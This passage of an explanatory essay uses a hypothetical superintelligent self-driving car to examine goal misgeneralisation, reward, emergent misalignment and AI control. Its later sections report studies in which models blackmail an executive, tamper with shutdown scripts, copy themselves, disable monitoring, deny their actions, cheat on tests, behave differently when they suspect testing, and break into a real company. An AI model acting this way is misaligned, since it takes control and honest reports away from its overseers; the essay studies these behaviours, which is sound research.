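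Another remedy is to train for the lowest worst-case *regret* instead of the highest average score. Regret is how far a car's score on a road falls short of the best possible score. Suppose the station is at the end of the road on 999 training roads and halfway along on one. A car that always drives to the end averages 0.999, and a car that goes to the station averages 1. Training that stops when the average is close to its maximum could easily produce the first car. But the first car has a worst-case regret of 1, while the second has none. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the problem can persist when training only approximately maximises the average, but not when training achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

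Both remedies need training situations in which the car would act differently depending on which goal it has. A manufacturer can easily move the station, but it is much harder to give a superintelligent car a realistic chance to take over the traffic signals and see whether it does. A car that recognised the test would also have a reason to pass it.

### Reward as a cause of habits

One of the three goals in the table was "keep the score high". Alexander Turner, whose work on power-seeking counted the goals that favour staying switched on, thinks this goal is unlikely to be the main result of training. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that people read too much into the word "reward". During training, a reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations.

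He imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was just doing, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. But it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened that motive, and the robot has no reason to press the button itself. If the robot works in a blue room, it also sees blue walls every time it succeeds, but few people worry that it will come to pursue blue walls.

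One objection is that training selects agents that score highly, and so should select agents that want a high score. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for everything that correlates with a high score, including clearing up the rubbish. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he cites evolution as an example.

The CoinRun agents fit his account, since they ran past the coin and its ten points. They were trained with an algorithm from the family that the essay covers, which adjusts the policy directly without using a model of the world. Turner accepts that some other algorithms provably lead to the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent tries everything, which no sensible machine would do in the real world. He also had not yet analysed what happens when developers start from a pre-trained language model, as they would for a general-purpose car. He expects intelligent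 agents to care about reward a little, as some people do. Gwern, a well-known writer on AI, disagrees more broadly and holds that reward is the target for a wide range of training algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum. The disagreement is partly about design, because engineers can build a car to pursue predicted score by having it predict the score of each plan and pick the highest.

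If Turner is right about the car, Cohen and colleagues' argument that it would tamper with the company's app to send itself 10s loses one of its premises. But the car might still interfere with its scoring. In a footnote to Turner's essay, his colleague Quintin Pope remarks that the machine would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the machine's values. A car that wanted only clear roads would have the same reason to control its scoring.

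The policy might also have no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues tested for this by comparing how likely an agent with a goal and a fixed routine were to produce a given path through a small grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from an agent with a goal, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised one route and then got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger systems. The test also looks only at behaviour, and the researchers say their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers. Their results show that training can produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong thing, which is enough to send a car to the wrong place, but not that it can produce a planner that would work out how to stop people from correcting it.

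### Narrow training with broad effects

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal, but it was still narrow. In language models, however, training on one task can change behaviour on unrelated ones. This matters because a company might build its car by *fine-tuning* a general model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here of driving.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model also expressed a desire to preserve itself and talked of taking over the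 world. It notes that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had picked afterwards because they gave interesting results, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The original experiment had two controls. One set of models learned to answer the same requests with secure code. Another learned to give the same insecure code to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley's team suggested that the insecure code caused broad misalignment because it implied malice, which it doesn't when the user wants it for teaching. If so, a general model that learned to cut off other drivers might also become worse in ways unrelated to traffic, although none of these experiments involved driving.

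Training might reward a car for bad behaviour by accident, even though a manufacturer would not deliberately train it on malicious examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks with flawed tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models went on to pretend to share their trainers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy tested was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated, but it no longer became broadly misaligned.

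Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The instructions hinted at how to cheat. The researchers then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, two of which came from scenarios about control. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that monitors it. In the other, the model ran a trading programme that the firm would expand if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could invent a violation.

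In the five runs that learned to cheat, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose as cheating increased, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. Models that learned to cheat under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that did not cheat. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which inoculation gave no measurable benefit, so whether it works may depend on the model or the set-up.

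They also tried changing the model's opinions first, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described this kind of cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model defended this view even when an opponent argued against it. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the others, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. A carmaker therefore can't rely on the views a general model expresses before driving training to predict what that training will do to it.

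### Where the broad effects come from, and how to reduce them

Part of the explanation seems to lie in the text language models are trained on before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that can push the model towards misalignment. In the original training text, quotations from morally dubious characters activate it most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening single patterns made as many as 62 per cent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back nearly to normal. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these patterns found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the insecure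 code made GPT-4o more likely to act like a kind of character already in its training text, rather than teaching it to be malicious.

The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared nearly all of the results with matched harmless training, which had almost no effect. They measured how much bad behaviour increased as a share of the largest increase possible, so a model whose rate of bad answers rose from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5. The eight models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The highest-scoring model had also lost some general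 ability, so incompetence may account for part of its score, and the lowest-scoring model has an unusual architecture that the fine-tuning method may not have fully reached. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions, although it did make answers to other questions more discriminatory.

Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation between the effect and model size. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't test Schreiber and Goldstein's suggestion that the effect becomes consistent only above 200 billion. If that suggestion is right, a superintelligent car would be at greater risk of the effect, because it would presumably be larger than that.

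Stopping the training earlier often helps to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found seven training runs on insecure code in which open models became misaligned. The models usually learned to write the code first, and in five of the runs, stopping before they became misaligned would have kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models they tried misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than 10 per cent of the skill. Reckless driving is probably closer to the medical case, since both endanger people directly. Other researchers have tried adding a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour outside the task, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

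Some remedies only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when it was told to fill in a template formatted as code. In another test, models learned recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. One of them gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Even GPT-4.1 models trained on the original control, in which the code had a teaching purpose, gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class. A car could similarly pass every standard test and behave badly only on roads that resembled the worst part of its training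 data.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned, which makes it hard to treat the misalignment as a settled goal. Most of these experiments also measure short answers, and an answer expressing a wish to rule the world does not show that the model would pursue a plan to do so. Jose and Stastny's scenarios are better evidence about control because the model has to act, but they too are brief and artificial.

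### A driver trained on driving and a general model taught to drive

Goal misgeneralisation can happen to a car that has learned only to drive, since it happened to the CoinRun agents, which had learned only their game. If every training trip ended at a kerb with a yellow line, the car might learn to look for yellow lines. The specialist car would then stop in the wrong places, but its owner would notice and could have it retrained.

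Emergent misalignment probably doesn't carry over to such a car. If the effect depends on characters that a model has learned from human writing, a network trained only on driving data has no villains to imitate. It might still learn that some driving habits go together. Human drivers who tailgate may also tend to speed, so a system that had learned from recordings of them might speed more after training that rewarded tailgating. That change would affect other driving habits, but it wouldn't give the car new goals outside driving.

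The one-trip car and the open-ended car both need abilities far beyond driving, and their goals may depend on how they get those abilities. If training on transport alone could produce a superintelligence, which Dung leaves open, the car's goals would not come from human writing, but they might come from whatever had reliably led to high scores. Over many varied tasks, that could well include money, energy and access, much as it included keys for the agent that opened chests.

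The more obvious way to build a general car today is to fine-tune a language model on driving. Such a car could learn a wrong goal from the roads it trained on, and could learn to misbehave more broadly by exploiting loopholes in its driving score. It would also keep many of the original model's tendencies. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless control data in these experiments changed the models' general behaviour very little. Fine-tuning on good driving would probably leave a well-behaved model well behaved, but for the same reason it would not make the model care only about driving.

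## What driving systems and general AI agents have done

Nobody has built the one-trip car or the open-ended car, so evidence about them must come from systems that partly resemble them. Game-playing programs and driving policies have a narrow task but can do almost nothing outside it. Language-model agents can do many things, and people often give them one narrow task, but nobody trained them for that task alone.

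### AlphaZero's closed world

AlphaZero combines great skill with a very narrow goal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. A win scored +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. AlphaZero began with random moves and knew only the rules, but after four hours of training it played better than Stockfish, a champion chess program. It then played Stockfish 100 times without losing a game.

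AlphaZero plans, so it is a better test of the argument about narrow goals than a calculator would be. In chess it examines about 80,000 positions a second and favours moves that seem likely to lead to a win. It has something like instrumental goals within the game, since it captures pieces when that helps it win, even though it earns no points for capturing them.

All of this planning is about moves on the board. The network's input is the last eight positions, the player's colour and some counters for rules such as castling and repetition. Its output is a choice among 4,672 encoded moves, because there are 64 squares from which to pick up a piece and 73 ways to move it. The program gives every illegal move a probability of zero. AlphaZero cannot consider a plan to cut the power to its opponent's computer, because it has no way to represent one.

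AlphaZero is good evidence that great skill can serve a narrow goal, but almost no evidence that a narrow goal removes the reason to seek control. It never sought control of anything outside its games, but none of its available moves reaches beyond the board, so this was certain whether or not narrow goals keep powerful agents from seeking control. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that they do should still think so after learning how AlphaZero behaved.

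### Cars that learned from each other

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) applied the same method to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built a simulator called GIGAFLOW, in which up to 150 road users share a map and one neural network controls them all. Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable driving and crossing a stop line on red. The weights on these terms vary at random, so some simulated drivers are cautious and a few may drive against traffic.

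After training on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any recordings of human drivers, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In a longer simulated test, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison is skewed in the policy's favour because it shared the road with copies of itself that the researchers had set to drive safely.

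The policy receives the car's speed and position in the lane, the nearby road edges, lanes and traffic lights, the distance to its next waypoint and, during training, up to 20 other road users within 200 metres. It chooses among 12 actions, each of which changes the car's acceleration forwards, backwards or sideways, and it has no memory of earlier decisions. It can still take account of the road some way ahead, and it took a different route when the researchers put an obstruction 156 metres away. But it has no representation of the company that owns it, and no sequence of its actions could buy a power station. As with AlphaZero, the fact that it doesn't interfere with the electricity market is therefore no evidence about whether a superintelligent system with the same goal would.

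An agent that discounts later rewards can score higher by running a red light than by waiting, if the wait is long enough. Suppose arriving immediately scores 1, each second of delay reduces that score by 1 per cent, and crossing on red subtracts 0.5. Waiting ten seconds leaves 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which is better than the 0.5 from running the light. Waiting two minutes leaves only 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30, which is worse. The team avoided this problem by keeping red lights to ten seconds or less during training.

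On the benchmarks, the trained policy sometimes met much longer red lights, and the team found that it handled them well. A maximiser with the same discounting might have calculated that it should go. The policy was more like the bundle of rules that Grace describes, and its waiting supports Turner's view that reward creates habits. This is mildly reassuring about the specialist car, but less so about a superintelligent car that makes a new plan for each situation, because it could work out that the old habit no longer served its goal.

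GIGAFLOW's results also come entirely from simulation. *Pictura* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's agents act on information that few onboard sensors could supply. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with other software, as a step towards using it in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting models performed worse than GIGAFLOW's. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has agents learn from images, but their world still consists of boxes for road users, lines for the map and the states of the traffic lights. That world contains no owner, bank or off switch, so a policy cannot learn about them by training there.

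### General models inside driving systems

Driving software may not always have such limited knowledge. Developers have started to build it from vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of images and text and contain information about much more than roads.

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the robotaxi company Waymo fine-tuned Google's general-purpose Gemini model on driving data. The resulting model, EMMA, receives camera images, the car's recent positions and a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and it writes the car's future path as a list of coordinates. It can first describe the scene in words and explain its decision. The only training signal it needs for planning a path is a record of where the car went, so it learns to continue the paths of recorded drivers and isn't scored on how well it transports people. A separate navigation system chooses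 the route.

Hwang and colleagues say that EMMA, a research model, cannot combine its camera images with lidar or radar, needs expensive simulation to be tested properly, and requires more computing power than conventional systems.

Waymo's cars on the road use a hybrid system, described in the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model trained with Gemini interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that "milliseconds really matter" when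 something appears from behind a parked car.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the vision-language model's contributions "hints", and reports that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. A separate system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This check is a sensible way to prevent crashes, but because it inspects only paths, it would not catch a car that was trying to gain influence by some other means.

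Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of "end-to-end" systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that it had tried this and found that such systems alone could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so. The dispute is mostly about how to drive safely, and an end-to-end network can contain as little information about the wider world as GIGAFLOW's policy.

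*VLM-CASE* (2026) describes the typical arrangement in the research literature as a vision-language model that makes high-level decisions and a simpler controller that carries them out. In some newer designs, the general model itself becomes the driving policy. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) starts from such a model, which its developers trained further on material from robotics, healthcare, retail, logistics and driving, including 100,000 new driving examples. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that a later model in the family has 32 billion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GIGAFLOW's six million. Carmakers can compress it into smaller models that run in a vehicle.

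Most software that steers cars is still narrowly competent, but engineers increasingly start with a general model and restrict what it can do. Like Drexler's translation system, the result has broad knowledge and narrow outputs. A vision-language model may know what a bank is, but if it can only suggest a path for the next few seconds, it can't open an account. This is a strong safeguard as long as the outputs stay narrow. If a company later let the same model talk to customers, order repairs and buy electricity, the model would be much closer to the one-trip car, and the company could learn little from its driving record about how it would use those powers. Waymo says its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but even if that figure is exactly right, it measures only how well the cars drive.

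### Language-model agents and the off switch

In tests of language-model agents, researchers can give the system information that somebody is about to stop it, along with a way to prevent this. AlphaZero and GIGAFLOW had neither. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reviews three sets of such tests.

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that gave 16 models from several developers an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways of achieving the assigned goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Explicitly telling the models not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not stop it. Anthropic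 said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

Palisade Research, an independent research group, used a simpler test in May 2025. It asked models to solve a series of maths problems, warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down, and checked whether they let the script run, rewrote it or disabled it.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. In one test, the model was pursuing a goal when it learned from messages that it was not working as intended and would be replaced. In about 2 per cent of cases it tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement. In a separate test, its assigned goal conflicted with what the user wanted, and in 19 per cent of cases it secretly altered its results to favour the goal. When the researchers asked what it had done, it almost always denied the action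 or gave a different explanation.

| Model and behaviour | Condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 tampers with the shutdown script | No instruction to allow shutdown | 79 of 100 runs |
| o3 tampers with the shutdown script | Told to allow itself to be shut down | 7 of 100 runs |
| Grok 4 interferes with shutdown | Told that shutdown overrides every other instruction | About 90% |
| o1 tries to disable its monitoring | Told strongly to pursue its goal | About 5% |
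| o1 tries to disable its monitoring | Without that strong instruction | Under 1% |

The most useful evidence comes from comparing each model's behavior under different instructions. Adding one sentence about allowing shutdown reduced o3's tampering by about nine tenths, and o1 rarely attacked its monitoring unless the researchers had told it to pursue its goal strongly. Apollo said its tests measured whether the model could see scheming as a way to reach its goal, not how inclined it was to scheme.

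Resistance to shutdown also varies between developers' models. The Claude and Gemini models followed the shutdown procedure almost every time in Palisade's initial trials, but elsewhere *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* says they showed the lowest compliance, which is probably a slip for the lowest resistance. These models had the same task and the same chance to interfere as o3, so those two conditions are not enough to produce resistance. Training also makes a large difference, and a manufacturer could presumably use it to make a general-purpose car less likely to resist being switched off.

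### A goal or confused instructions

The natural reading of Palisade's result is that o3 disabled the shutdown script to finish the maths problems, much as Russell's robot makes sure nobody can switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. But the model might also have misunderstood what the researchers wanted. They had asked it to solve the problems and then told it that carrying on would trigger a shutdown, so it might have thought that disabling the script would help them.

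In October 2025, after criticism of its set-up, Palisade revised its instructions to make clear that complying with shutdown came before everything else. Resistance fell, which suggests that unclear instructions had caused a good deal of it. It persisted in most of the models, however, so confusion was probably not the whole explanation. Grok 4 hardly seemed to respond to the change, and its resistance rate of 90 per cent is difficult to attribute to the wording.

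The remaining resistance to shutdown need not come from a goal in any strong sense. Palisade suggests that part of the cause may be reinforcement learning on maths and coding, which mainly rewards correct final answers. A model that got past obstacles during this training would have scored well, even if one of the obstacles was an instruction. It might then disable a shutdown script out of habit, without reasoning that it needs to stay on. GIGAFLOW's policy may have learned to wait at red lights in a similar way, although its designers wanted that habit.

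Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when it told them they would never run again. Confusion about which instruction takes priority is a poor explanation, because the extra information doesn't change the priority. Instrumental reasoning explains the result better, because a model that expects to run again could finish the problems later. Imitation also explains it better, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down. Either would produce much the same behaviour.

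Anthropic's later work suggests that imitation plays some part. In May 2026 it reported that the rate of blackmail in its test fell from 65 to 19 per cent after it trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. More recent Claude models blackmail rarely or never in the original test. The stories did not make blackmail less useful for the task, so the training must have changed what the model was willing to do. When its agents worked independently in high-risk scenarios, Anthropic still found other problems, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

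The test results may also understate the problem. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it thought it was being tested. A car could similarly mislead its manufacturer by obeying its remote stop when it recognised a test.

The passenger loses the use of the stop whether the car disabled it because of a goal, a habit or a misunderstanding, but the cause affects how the problem can be fixed. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, and further training may change a habit, but a car with a goal that the stop threatens has a reason to resist both. In December 2025, Palisade extended its work from software to a robot and again saw some resistance, even though the instructions allowed shutdown.

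### What the agents went beyond their tasks to get

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

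This company was real, unlike the one in Anthropic's emails. METR's finding is compatible with LeCun's view that machines have no urge to dominate anyone, but these agents still went beyond the narrow task they were given. The break-in also fits the worry about a car that learns to keep its score high, although an interest in how an evaluation works is not a lasting desire for reward.

None of these agents sought control of the world. Models in the shutdown tests altered a script, models in the email tests tried to prevent one decision, and o1 occasionally tried to copy itself or switch off its monitoring. One explanation is that their tasks needed nothing more. Once o3 had disabled the script, it could go on solving maths problems, and taking over the laboratory would not have helped. The one-trip car likewise continues its trip after it disconnects the operator's stop, and does not seek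 further control.

Another explanation is that the models were not capable of more. Palisade's researchers thought that models then could not plan independently well enough to carry out a serious strategy of self-preservation. If the limited task kept the interference small, a superintelligent car with a bounded goal might never do anything worse than jam its remote stop, but if the reason was limited ability, more capable systems would interfere on a larger scale.

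The agents are also an imperfect guide because none of them was trained only on transport. Some of their behaviour may come from human writing, as in the emergent misalignment experiments. A car trained only on transport would not have that influence, and it might never have been rewarded for getting round an instruction. It would also lack whatever made the Claude and Gemini models accept shutdown so reliably.

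The shutdown tests mostly varied the wording of the instructions and the choice of model. They would be more informative about the car if they also varied the scope of the task. Researchers could ask one group of models to solve exactly ten problems and another to solve as many as possible, then give both groups the same chance to disable the script or acquire more computing power. If the second group acquired more computing power than ten problems require, that would be direct evidence that an open-ended task leads models to seek more control than a bounded one does.
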